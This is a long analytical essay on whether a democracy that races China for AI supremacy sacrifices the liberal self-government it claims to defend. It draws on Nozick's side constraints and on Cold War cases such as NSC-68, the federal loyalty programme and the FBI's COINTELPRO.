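# The argument that racing against autocracy sacrifices the values it defends

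## The argument and its five premises

Many people believe democracies must build the most powerful artificial intelligence before their authoritarian rivals, especially China. Critics object that a government that uses secrecy, surveillance and control of industry to win will ruin the free institutions that made winning worthwhile. The American diplomat George Kennan raised the same worry in 1946 about the contest with the Soviet Union.

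### The race, and why democracy comes into it

An AI race is a competition between states to be the first to have the most capable AI, or the power it gives. The states are nearly always the United States and China. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology develops.

The race is official policy in Washington. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) show how widely politicians share the idea of a race, though they think the idea is mistaken. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, wants to "outrace" China in innovation. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

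The goal of the race is less settled. Some have in mind a general lead in AI, with better models, more chips, and wider use in industry and the armed forces. Others mean superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, place it beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They suggest superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. Some writers think that the first state to have it would hold a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic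 bomb, to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on superintelligence, so it may not be racing for it at all.

Observers also disagree about the size of the American lead. Dan Wang, in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of the Chinese ones, with roughly seven times the computing capacity, but China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electrical generation since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best models at two to three months. The race is close by either estimate, and a government in a close race will find it hard to refuse a measure that promises faster progress.

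The defence of democracy is the reason given for caring who wins the race. A liberal democracy is a state with free elections, civil liberties and courts that can bind the government. An autocracy is a state where voters cannot remove the rulers in free elections and independent courts cannot restrain them. In a June 2026 post reported by Townhall (2026), Cruz wrote that free markets and free speech should drive AI, rather than "surveillance, espionage, propaganda, and social control". Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, describes the underlying fear that people will soon run their health, their money and their children's schooling through AI systems, and that Chinese systems could spread the norms of a government that watches its citizens and suppresses dissent. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the defence of liberal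 democracy the most common motive for wanting to beat China to superintelligence.

The political contrast between China and the United States is real, but it has become less clear. *Democracy Report 2026*, the annual survey of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), places China among the lowest scorers in the world and finds that the United States has lost its standing as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. V-Dem requires a liberal democracy to have free and fair elections, and a legislature, courts and rule of law strong enough to check the executive. The United States still has the elections, so V-Dem now classes it as an electoral democracy, as *Losing Liberal Democracy* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) explains. The report attributes the decline to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, so the decline is not evidence that an AI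 race harms democracy. But it does mean that nobody can take for granted what an American victory in that race would protect.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. The point of winning the AI race is to protect certain values: free elections, civil liberties and government under law.
2. Racing brings secrecy, surveillance and state direction (government control over what AI companies build, for whom and on what terms).
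3. Secrecy, surveillance and state direction damage those values.
4. The damage lasts.
5. Avoiding defeat does not outweigh the damage.

Therefore, a democracy that races in this way sacrifices what it set out to defend.

Premise 1 limits the argument to people who want to win the race in order to defend values such as freedom. The Action Plan also promises economic and military benefits, and someone who wants only those can consistently accept the next three premises. Cruz cannot consistently accept them, since he gives freedom as the reason to win. The argument is therefore an internal criticism, which tries to show that the racer's methods defeat the racer's own aim.

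The second premise is about political pressure. Schneier on Security's *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (2019) described what was then the conventional view among foreign policy experts, that the United States is at a disadvantage because it holds back from collecting its citizens' data, while China, a surveillance state without such limits, gathers what it likes and feeds it to its AI. Anyone who believes this has a motive to loosen the limits on the United States. The premise uses "brings" rather than the stronger "requires" because a frightened or opportunistic government may adopt measures that do nothing to improve its chances in the race.

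People draw two different conclusions from these premises, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. The strong conclusion is that a victory won this way is worthless. The weak conclusion is that the damage makes victory less valuable and so limits what a government may do to win.

An example with invented numbers shows how the weak and strong conclusions differ. Suppose defeat scores 0 and victory with free institutions intact scores 100. A package of surveillance powers would raise the chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, but would reduce the value of victory to 80. The country's expected score is 50 without the powers (half of 100) and 48 with them (60 per cent of 80), so it should refuse them. If the same powers raised the chance to 70 per cent, the expected score would be 56, and it should accept them. Someone who holds the weak conclusion weighs every measure this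 way, comparing the damage it does with the improvement in the odds. On the strong conclusion, the measures reduce the value of victory to 0, the same as defeat, so no improvement in the odds could justify them.

These scores can't be exact, but they show how much more a defender of the strong conclusion has to prove. Premise 3 is only about damage, and plenty of damaged democracies are still worth living in. The defender has to show that the damage is permanent and close to total.

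### What each reply denies

Defenders of the race have three main replies, and each is aimed at a different premise.

One objection denies premise 2 by claiming that the measures are not needed. If better chips, more money and freer research are enough to win, a democracy can race and keep its institutions. Anyone who makes this objection shares some ground with the argument, since they have no reason to want the measures either. But even if a country could win without secrecy and surveillance, its government might not try to.

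Anyone who defends the measures as temporary is denying premise 4. Suppose the surveillance powers lapse after the race and the value of victory recovers from 80 points to 95. At a 60 per cent chance of winning, the package then has an expected value of 57 points, compared with 50 without it, so a package that was not worth adopting becomes worth adopting. The damage done during the race still counts, but much less depends on it.

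The reply "losing is worse" rejects premise 5. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and police, gave this answer to people worried about surveillance. He granted that there were "huge dangers" but said "you will have far fewer rights if America's not in the lead". (Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes him in order to disagree.) Karp is in effect giving defeat a lower score. If defeat scores minus 100 instead of 0, the original package, with its modest gain in the odds and its lasting damage, comes out ahead by 8 points to 0. This refutes the strong conclusion but not the weak one, because a measure that damages free institutions without improving the chance of winning is a pure loss however bad defeat would be. Karp's reply therefore cannot justify a surveillance programme until someone has shown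 that the programme makes winning more likely.

### Three claims that resemble it

Critics of the race often raise several objections together. Three of them are easy to mistake for the argument about values, but answering one of them does not answer that argument.

One objection to racing is that it risks war. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They also note that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where the United States and China could already end up fighting. This harm would come from a frightened rival's actions, and would be just as likely if the racing democracy kept all its liberties.

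Another argument against racing is that it makes AI unsafe. This worries Arbel and Tokson most. They hold that a race rewards speed, which is incompatible with caution, and they cite US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's claim that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims do not quite match those of the people it serves. Rendall and colleagues fear that humans could lose control of superintelligence, in which case no government would have won anything. The argument about values applies even if the AI does exactly what its owners tell it and the United States wins, because it would still matter who those owners are and whether any court or voter can restrain them.

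These two claims are separate from the argument about values because they would also apply to a race between two autocracies. Such a race would still carry the dangers of war and unsafe AI, but neither country would have free institutions to sacrifice.

The remaining claim is that no race exists. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too fast for anyone to stay ahead. OpenAI kept its methods quiet when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, but the release itself showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, is subtitled "the race that isn't one". On the left, the claim tends to come with an accusation against Silicon Valley. A writer in Common Dreams holds that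 Silicon Valley is racing only itself, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* in January 2025 to tell the new president that America must win "the AI War".

This last claim is in tension with the argument about values, although the same people often make both. Anyone who says that racing would spoil the victory grants, at least for the sake of argument, that victory is possible. If it isn't, there is no defeat to avoid either, and premise 5 needs no further argument. The practical warning holds in both cases, because a government that wrongly believes it is in a race can build the same surveillance system as one that is right.

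Robert Wright, in his newsletter Nonzero, raises a separate doubt about whether American dominance through AI would be good for the world, even if the race changed nothing at home. He challenges the value of winning by listing American attacks on other countries, from Grenada in 1983 to Venezuela in January 2026.

### Who makes the argument

The argument is not confined to one political party. Robert Maginnis is a retired US Army officer and a senior fellow at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group. In *We could win the AI war and still lose*, published by Fox News in April, Maginnis (2026) warns that America could win the AI war and still lose its freedoms. He supports the race and thinks the pace and scale of American investment are right. But he fears that the systems built to outcompete Beijing will be used at home, through "thousands of small decisions made in the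 name of speed", until Americans have "the same architecture of control" as the Chinese. He wants Congress to specify the human oversight required for automated decisions about citizens. He says expressly that the purpose is not to slow the race, so he accepts the weak conclusion and would reject the strong one.

Critics on the left come closer to the strong version of the argument. The Intercept (2019) was already mocking nationalists who wanted to beat China first and ask what all the AI was for later. A more recent piece in Common Dreams doubts that a race is "worth running, let alone winning" if the prize is constant tracking and a thin layer of very rich technology owners at the top. Common Dreams's attack on the "dishonest narrative" calls AI-powered surveillance at home a greater threat to American democracy than any influx of Chinese values. It also describes the Chinese threat as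 largely a performance. Maginnis, who has studied threats to American security for half a century, plainly disagrees, and they share very little beyond premises 2 and 3.

Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, takes a position between these two. He wants the United States to build a lead over China and then, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, to use that lead to work on safety. GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* asks him how democracies can win "without sacrificing the very values they’re trying to protect". He answers that they should stay ahead and also keep the technology from concentrating too much power in companies and the state, though he is relying on the state to win.

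## Which values are at stake, and what it means to become like a rival

A politician who promises to defend the country against an autocracy may mean its independence, its prosperity, or the liberal self-government that premise 1 describes. During the Cold War, Americans seldom had to say which they meant. According to Defense One (2018), both parties saw Moscow as a threat to the American homeland and to the country's founding ideals.

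A country can remain independent or grow richer without gaining liberal self-government. The Soviet Union kept its independence by defeating Germany in 1945, but its people were no freer afterwards. China has grown much richer under one-party rule. The charge that racing against autocracy is self-defeating therefore has force only to the extent that the race is meant to protect liberal self-government.

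Most supporters of the race probably want all three. Suppose a voter gives independence 40 points out of 100, prosperity 20 and self-government 40. Even if racing destroyed self-government, victory would be worth 60 points to her, so she would reject the strong conclusion that such a victory is worthless. A critic might reply that she overrates independence, since people who live under a home-grown dictator are hardly independent. That is fair, but a conquered people would have to expel a foreign army before it could govern itself, so she has reason to value independence even if self-government is all she ultimately wants.

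### Rights as goals and rights as constraints

People who agree that liberty should be protected can still disagree about what may be done to protect it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick explained why in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). One way to care about rights is to treat them as a goal and aim for as few violations as possible, whoever commits them. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" because it seeks the fewest total violations, as utilitarianism seeks the greatest total happiness. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing and burning its way through part of a town, and an official could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If the goal is to minimise violations, the official should punish him, since one injustice would prevent many.

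The alternative is to treat rights as side constraints, or limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. On this view, the official may not punish the innocent man, whatever the mob does next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives a starker case: A may not kill B even if that is the only way to stop W from killing three other people.

Refusing to commit one violation to prevent more can look irrational, but Nozick defended it on the grounds that people are separate. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the same person benefits. A society is not a single person who can make that trade. To sacrifice one citizen for the rest, Nozick wrote, "uses him and benefits the others. Nothing more." He took the idea from Immanuel Kant, who held that people are ends and never merely means. American officials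 used the same language in NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper that shaped Cold War strategy. First Things' *America's Ideological Temptation* quotes its description of the American side as "the free society that values the individual as an end in himself". A government that claims to defend such a society has some reason to accept limits on how it treats its own citizens.

Suppose a government in an AI race could detain 1,000 citizens without trial, and that this would cut by five percentage points the chance of defeat by an autocracy that would detain 100,000. On average, the measure would prevent 5,000 detentions and cause 1,000. People who treat rights as a goal should support it if detentions are all that matter, but people who treat rights as constraints should reject it, even if the government were certain to release everyone the day the race ended.

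So a critic who accepts side constraints doesn't need premise 4, that the damage lasts, or premise 5, that avoiding defeat does not outweigh it. But her complaint is that the measure is wrong even if it protects liberty overall, whereas the argument about the race is that the measure defeats its own aim. Her complaint also covers less, because Nozick's constraints protect individuals from being used. A president could gather control of AI into his own office, with grave results for self-government, without using any particular person in that way.

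A defender of the detentions might object that a government, unlike a bystander, has a special duty to protect its citizens, and that leaving them to a foreign dictatorship would breach it. Such a duty is plausible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) notes that many people believe parents have special duties to their own children. Special duties usually have limits, though. A father may save his own child before two strangers, but few people would let him kill a stranger's child to get an organ for his own.

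### When the stakes are high enough

Strict constraints are hardest to accept when following them would lead to disaster. In the standard example, a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. An absolutist still forbids the torture. Other philosophers hold that a constraint binds only up to a threshold, beyond which the consequences determine whether the act is permissible. Someone with this view might forbid torture to save two people but permit it to save a thousand. On a sliding-scale version, a worse act needs higher stakes to justify it. Michael Walzer's idea of a "supreme emergency" applies similar reasoning to war. Nozick himself, in a footnote, left open whether constraints may give way to avert "catastrophic moral horror".

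A threshold view lets a critic oppose mass surveillance in an ordinary contest with China while admitting that some defeats would be bad enough to justify it. But it is hard to say where the threshold should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why it should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred, and also describes an odd result. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it might be permissible to put one more person in danger, because it would then be permissible to kill an innocent person to save everyone else.

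An official who wants a new power has a reason to describe the danger as just large enough to justify it. A warning that China is months away from a decisive advantage would serve that purpose well.

### Four kinds of resemblance

Constraints and thresholds concern what a government may do, but critics of the race also worry about what the country would become. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Applying this rule requires knowing what "more like" means. It could mean that a democracy uses the same tools as its adversaries, uses them on the same targets, lacks the checks they lack, or pursues the same ends.

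Facial recognition shows the difference. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces the history of six AI systems, each in a different country. Two of them recognise faces, using much the same tool. British police scan crowds from vans, and Moscow's metro has Sfera, which the city introduced so that passengers could pay their fares by face.

British police use facial recognition vans to look for suspects and catch wanted criminals, while Russian police use Moscow's Sfera system to keep protesters off the streets. By 2022, Russian police had used Sfera to detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests, and people who had protested in the past reported being arrested ahead of big holidays, before any new protest had begun. British police also face more checks, though these are limited. Auditors from the University of Essex found that officers using the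 vans had wide discretion, and Britain regulates the technology through a patchwork of recommendations. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement and intelligence work from its restrictions.

### The charge of moral equivalence

Defenders of the West have long accused those who say that a democracy is becoming like its enemy of drawing a false moral equivalence. Jeane Kirkpatrick, who was Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, gave this reply its name in a 1985 essay, "The Myth of Moral Equivalence". *The Return of Moral Equivalence* (Pham, 2007) describes a quarrel in which critics judged Western democracies by utopian standards until no distinction remained between the American and Soviet sides. The novelist E. L. Doctorow, for example, did liken the two superpowers. Partisan Review (1986) quoted him as saying that each used the "demonic other" to justify its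 espionage, assassinations and invasions.

The conservative writer William F. Buckley raised the objection in reply to protesters who had equated Reagan's defence budget with Mikhail Gorbachev's. He said this was like equating a man who pushes old ladies out of the way of a bus with a man who pushes them in front of it, on the grounds that both push old ladies around. Claremont McKenna College reproduces the reply from a column by William Safire.

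The objection succeeds against resemblance in tools, since both sides had missiles and both now have cameras and language models. It is much weaker against resemblance in checks on government power. A Time essay attacked Dr. Seuss's fable of the arms race for treating the two sides as alike, when democracy and constitutional government divided them. If that is the difference, a measure that frees the democratic government from constitutional limits makes it more like its rival, whatever the measure's purpose.

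Buckley's comparison also relies on the old lady being pushed for her own good and on everyone being able to see the bus. Jonah Goldberg borrowed the comparison in *When push comes to torture* (2006) to defend the CIA's harsh treatment of terrorism suspects. But the suspects were not the people being saved, and because the CIA had held them in secret, the public could not see whether their treatment was protecting people or endangering them.

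A regime consists partly of its practices. In *Taking off the blinkers* (2018), Glasius defines authoritarian practices as patterns of action meant to sabotage accountability, and argues that they occur inside democracies. In *What authoritarianism is … and is not* (2018), she objects to sorting whole states into types, partly because the sorting depends too heavily on elections. *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere* (2018) distinguishes illiberal practices, which infringe a person's autonomy and dignity, from authoritarian practices, which stop people from holding power to account. It uses the US National Security Agency's secret mass collection of data to illustrate both.

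Sania and colleagues take up this approach, and treat authoritarianism as a set of practices as well as a type of regime. They look for six characteristics:

- coercive capacity: the executive monopolises force and other means of compulsion
- information control: the state monopolises or manipulates channels of information, including by surveillance
- anticipatory repression: officials intimidate or coerce people before they act
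- boundary control: the state excludes particular groups, especially minorities, from political life and rights
- accountability erosion: someone weakens or removes oversight
- symbolic safeguards: oversight exists but nobody enforces it

The first two mostly describe tools, the next two targets, and the last two checks. None of the six requires a government to share an autocrat's goals. The researchers found features that enable such practices in both democracies and autocracies. Flock Safety, a company with cameras in over 6,000 American cities, keeps licence-plate records that police can search. They must log a reason for each search, but investigators found that the reasons were often too vague for a useful audit.

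The paper's six cases cannot show how common the practices are, and it leaves for later work the features of a political system that might counteract them. One case suggests that such features matter. Amsterdam built an algorithm called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud, found in testing that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens more often, and scrapped it after a series of audits. None of the other five systems has ended so clearly. So the paper supports the claim that a democracy can contain authoritarian practices, but not that such a democracy has become an autocracy. Still, Kirkpatrick's defenders can't assume that a regime survives whatever practices it adopts, because a country whose government stopped obeying courts, answering the press and holding fair elections would no longer be a liberal democracy.

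### Three hard cases

In the Second World War, democracies used many of the same measures as dictatorships. The United States and Germany both drafted young men and limited what families could buy. But Congress debated the American draft in public and passed it into law in 1940, and Americans kept voting in national elections throughout the war. They lost a great deal of liberty but could still vote out the people who had taken it away. A strict believer in side constraints might still condemn the draft because it sends some people to die for the benefit of others, but that objection is very different from the fear of becoming like the enemy.

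The internment of Japanese Americans is a harder case. In February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt signed an order that let the army remove people from military areas. The government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their homes on the West Coast and held most of them in camps without individual charges. About two-thirds were American citizens. The government acted openly. Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's orders, voters re-elected Roosevelt, and in December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had refused to leave.

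Internment shows that a country can become more like a rival while keeping its elections and courts. The government chose its targets by ancestry, which is a clear case of boundary control. These checks did little to protect the people interned. Immigrants from Japan could not become citizens and so could not vote, their children were a small minority, and the Supreme Court deferred to the army. Unless checks protect the people a measure targets, a majority can do as it likes to a minority. The United States still had not adopted the ends of Nazi Germany, which was murdering the people in its camps.

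Internment also fails by the standard of someone who treats rights as a goal, because the government violated the rights of 120,000 people without good evidence that it was preventing something worse. A commission that Congress set up concluded in the early 1980s that military necessity had not justified internment, and blamed race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership.

An intelligence agency might use AI to compile a secret list of Americans it suspects of helping China. Nobody on the list would go to prison, but some would lose a job offer or fail a security check and never learn why. The harm to each person would be far smaller than internment, but the agency would be harder to hold accountable, because people can't sue over a list they have never heard of and voters can't punish whoever drew it up. That makes the list mainly an authoritarian practice, whereas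 internment was mainly an illiberal one. The targets also matter, because a list that includes journalists and opposition politicians could affect who wins the next election. The list could stay partly secret and still be subject to accountability if, for instance, Congress published the criteria and let a judge with a security clearance review the names.

The argument about the race holds only if the democracy comes to resemble its rival in lacking checks on government. Using the same tools is not enough, as conscription shows. The critic doesn't have to prove that the two governments share the same ends, and a government that nobody can restrain may change its ends anyway, or hand its powers to a successor with worse ones. Whom the government targets matters most when the targets are people who cannot defend themselves or people whose job is to hold it to account. Premise 3 is therefore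 most defensible as the narrower claim that secrecy, surveillance and state direction damage liberal self-government when they prevent voters, courts or the people affected from discovering what the government is doing and stopping it. This gives the critic more to prove under premise 2, because she has to show that racing brings surveillance that escapes those checks, not just more surveillance.

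## Cold War warnings against becoming like the Soviet Union

Americans argued throughout the Cold War about how far a free country could go in fighting the Soviet Union before it began to resemble its enemy. Officials carried on much of the argument in secret papers, and some of those who warned of this danger also proposed or approved measures that later critics condemned. In the mid-1970s a Senate committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, discovered how far the FBI and the intelligence agencies had gone.

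### Kennan and NSC-68

In February 1946, Washington asked George Kennan, who was in charge of the American embassy in Moscow, whether to take a hard-line speech by Stalin at face value. His reply of 22 February became known as the Long Telegram. Kennan (1946), in *George Kennan's 'Long Telegram'*, described a police regime that believed it could never live permanently at peace with the United States. The last of his five closing pieces of advice was to keep the courage to cling to American methods. The greatest danger, he wrote, was that "we shall allow ourselves to become like those with whom we are coping".

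Kennan didn't say which practices he had in mind. But he had just compared communism to a parasite that feeds on diseased tissue, and had said that solving a problem at home was worth a thousand diplomatic notes. He also wanted the government to tell the public more about the Soviet Union, because he thought ignorance was making Americans hysterical. He seems to have feared that Americans would lose confidence in their free institutions and give them up. He was not proposing a ban on underhand methods, and Kotkin records that he was privately pressing for sabotage against the Soviets and in September 1946 urged officials to consider a preventive nuclear war.

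By 1950 the Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin and tested an atomic bomb, and the communists had won in China. Paul Nitze, who succeeded Kennan as head of policy planning at the State Department, led the drafting of *NSC 68*, a National Security Council report dated 7 April 1950. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* (2004) credits *NSC 68* with providing the intellectual basis for a vast military build-up.

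Nitze's group held that the integrity of the American system would survive "any measures, covert or overt, violent or non-violent" that served to frustrate the Kremlin. The measures only had to suit that purpose and not be so excessive or misdirected that America became the enemy of the people the Kremlin had enslaved. Both conditions concern effects abroad, so neither would protect Americans from their own government.

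The same chapter does set a stricter test, which allows a free society to use compulsion only as a last resort, when the need is "clear and compelling" and the overwhelming majority accepts the act as an exception. This test would have been a real safeguard if the majority had known what it was accepting, but the government kept the paper secret until 1975.

Nitze's group also anticipated the objection in the National Security Council paper. They conceded that if the public misunderstood the issues, the country might adopt measures that "would jeopardize the integrity of our system". They judged this a smaller risk than weakness, because a free society never wins completely, whereas "defeat at the hands of the totalitarian is total defeat". Alex Karp's reply about AI and rights depends on the same comparison.

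### Truman's veto and Hook's distinction

In September 1950, three months into the Korean War, Congress passed the Internal Security Act. The act required communist organisations and their "fronts" to register with the government. It also allowed the government to detain people who seemed likely to become spies or saboteurs during a war, invasion or insurrection. President Harry Truman vetoed it on 22 September.

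Truman (1950) objected most strongly to the bill's test for a communist front. A government board could label an organisation a front solely because its positions did not deviate from communist ones, so a group that campaigned for low-cost housing might be labelled one because communists also complained about slums. Since nobody could know in advance which opinions were safe, he expected people to stop expressing any. He wrote that stifling opinion was "a long step toward totalitarianism". Several Jewish organisations had urged him to veto the bill, which they called "the use of totalitarian methods to fight totalitarian dangers", according to JTA's *Major U.S. Jewish Organizations Urge President Truman to Veto Anti-Subversive Bill*.

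In much of his veto message, Truman argued that the bill would not work. The CIA and the departments of Justice, Defense and State all opposed it. One section required the Secretary of Defense to publish a list of vital defence plants, which Truman thought spies would gladly spend years trying to compile. He compared registering communists to asking thieves to register with the sheriff, and pointed out that an organisation could dissolve and start again under a new name. On this view, the bill would reduce liberty without improving security.

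Truman was more open to measures he thought useful. He said that requiring the Communist Party itself to register would not endanger traditional liberties, and that a detention law might be appropriate. He also praised the existing programme for keeping communists out of federal jobs.

Time reported that House members gave Truman's veto message little more than a glance before shouting "Vote! Vote!" They overrode the veto 286 to 48 without debate, and the Senate followed 57 to 10. Truman was right that requiring registration wouldn't work. The Communist Party fought the order to register to the Supreme Court, lost in 1961, and still didn't register.

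Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University and a former Marxist, made the most careful case for restrictions. In *Heresy, Yes—Conspiracy, No*, an essay of 1950 that he expanded into a book in 1953, he defined a heretic as someone who argues openly for unpopular ideas. A liberal society must protect heretics, including those who argue for communism. A conspirator works in secret and outside the rules by which people with different ideas compete. Hook thought that Communist Party members had joined an organisation that told them to infiltrate and deceive, so a university could refuse to employ them as teachers without punishing an opinion. He also attacked Joseph McCarthy, the senator who made a career of accusing officials of communism. (Hook later debated with Bertrand Russell whether to risk nuclear war rather than submit to Soviet rule.)

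Hook's distinction is sound, and Truman relied on something close to it when he said he would accept proof that the Communist Party controlled and financed a front. But the distinction is hard to apply because conspirators hide, so officials looking for them have to judge by what they can see, which is mostly opinions and acquaintances. Congress recognised that control was hard to prove and allowed the board to rely on opinions instead.

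### Covert action, the arms industry and a Seattle shipyard

In July 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower asked General James Doolittle to review the CIA's secret operations. In *Report on the Covert Activities of the Central Intelligence Agency*, Doolittle and colleagues (1954) told him that the enemy sought world domination by any means and that "There are no rules in such a game." They wanted a covert organisation that was, if necessary, more ruthless than the enemy's. They wrote that Americans would have to reconsider their ideas of "fair play" and might have to learn about and support a "fundamentally repugnant philosophy".

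The Doolittle Report went further than NSC-68, which had maintained that the right measures would leave American values intact. The Doolittle Report defended covert methods solely as necessary for survival. However, it concerned operations abroad and did not recommend using these methods on Americans.

Eisenhower gave his own warning in his farewell address on 17 January 1961. The United States had no permanent arms industry before the Second World War. By 1961, he said, the defence establishment directly employed three and a half million people, and the country spent more on military security each year than all its corporations earned in net income. The Church Committee's *The Foreign and Military Intelligence Operations of the United States* describes a similar change in intelligence, which Americans had improvised in wartime and neglected in peacetime for more than 150 years.

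Eisenhower thought the country needed the arms industry, but he feared its "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". The word "unsought" means that harm could occur without anyone breaking the law or intending it. In a less quoted passage, he also worried that federal money might come to dominate scholars and that a "scientific-technological elite" might capture public policy.

The courts took up the question in the case of Eugene Robel, a communist machinist at a Seattle shipyard. Under the law that Truman had vetoed, Robel committed a crime by keeping his job after the Defense Department designated the yard a defence facility. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down that provision by six votes to two. Chief Justice Earl Warren included premise 1 of the argument about the race in his constitutional reasoning. He wrote that it would be ironic if the Court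 allowed the government to subvert freedom of association in the name of national defence, because that freedom is one of the liberties that make the country worth defending.

The ruling itself rested on a more limited objection, that the law covered every Party member, active or passive, in any job at a defence plant. Warren said Congress could still pass a narrower law to keep likely saboteurs out of sensitive posts. Justice Byron White, dissenting, objected that the majority had preferred its own estimate of the danger to that of Congress and the Defense Department.

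These warnings differ in ways that are easy to miss when they are quoted together. Kennan could support secret sabotage as long as Americans kept faith in their own institutions, while Truman and Warren defended freedom of opinion and association against a law that Congress had passed openly and by large majorities. The Church Committee dealt mainly with agencies that broke the law in secret. A clear statute and a judge's warrant would address many of the Committee's complaints, but would do little about the arms industry's influence, which worried Eisenhower, because that industry was legal and public.

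### The loyalty programme and COINTELPRO

Truman set up the federal loyalty programme by executive order in March 1947. Investigators checked the names of federal employees and applicants against FBI and other files, and loyalty boards heard the doubtful cases. To rule against someone, a board at first needed reasonable grounds to believe the person was disloyal, but from 1951 a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty was enough.

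Historians commonly estimate that the government screened more than five million people between 1947 and 1956, under the programme and Eisenhower's replacement for it. It dismissed about 2,700 of them, and about 12,000 resigned. Nobody knows how many of the 12,000 left because of an investigation, or how many people kept their jobs by staying quiet. The danger was real, since Soviet intelligence had recruited American officials in the 1930s and 1940s, but the boards could rely on anonymous accusations. Dorothy Bailey, a federal employee, lost her job on the word of informants whose names neither she nor the board knew. She sued, and in 1951 the Supreme Court split four to four, which left her dismissal in place.

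Bailey knew who had dismissed her, but the FBI's COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", worked in secret. The Church Committee's report *COINTELPRO* (1976) counts 2,370 actions that the Bureau approved under five programmes. More than half of these actions were against the Communist Party.

| Programme | Years | Some of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party USA | 1956–71 | Party members, and later civil rights leaders whom the FBI thought communists had influenced |
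| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | Party members and people who sponsored anti-war demonstrations with them |
| White Hate Groups | 1964–71 | 17 Klan organisations and nine others, including the American Nazi Party |
| Black Nationalist Hate Groups | 1967–71 | The Black Panthers, the nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference and most black student groups |
| New Left | 1968–71 | Students for a Democratic Society, underground newspapers and all of Antioch College |

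Some of the actions were silly, such as sending *Reader's Digest* articles to college administrators. In others, agents wrote anonymous letters accusing people of adultery to break up their marriages, or contacted employers to have people fired. They also spread false rumours that members of violent groups were police informers. Investigators asked an FBI section chief whether it was luck or planning that had kept these rumours from getting anyone killed, and he replied, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure."

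The FBI campaigned against Martin Luther King from late 1963 until his death in 1968. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), agents bugged his hotel rooms and mailed him a tape and a note, which he and his advisers understood as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself. The Bureau also suspected one of King's advisers of communist sympathies. When the local office concluded that he had none, headquarters told it to keep investigating, because there was no "substantial evidence that he is anti-Communist". Hook's distinction between heresy and conspiracy did not protect the adviser, because the Bureau wanted proof that he opposed communism.

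William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years, told the Church Committee that the Bureau had used the methods against Soviet agents and then "brought [them] home against any organization against which we were targeted". His testimony is some of the best evidence for premise 2, since it describes a democracy using methods from its contest with an autocracy against its own citizens. Supreme Court rulings had made it harder to prosecute communists openly, and FBI officials turned to secret action partly out of frustration, bypassing the courts' check on the government.

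The Soviet threat doesn't fully explain the FBI's conduct. Before the United States entered the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt had asked the FBI to file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. Officials could define the New Left only as "more or less an attitude", and the Committee's staff suspected some empire-building within the Bureau. The FBI drew techniques and a justification from the contest with Moscow, but it chose many of its later targets more because of American politics than because of Soviet espionage.

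This surveillance also produced little security. The FBI opened more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives between 1960 and 1974, but the Church Committee found that nobody had been prosecuted since 1957 under the main laws meant to justify them. FBI witnesses did think the programme against the Klan had worked, though one said it might have worked without the secret techniques, but more slowly.

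### Exposure and reform

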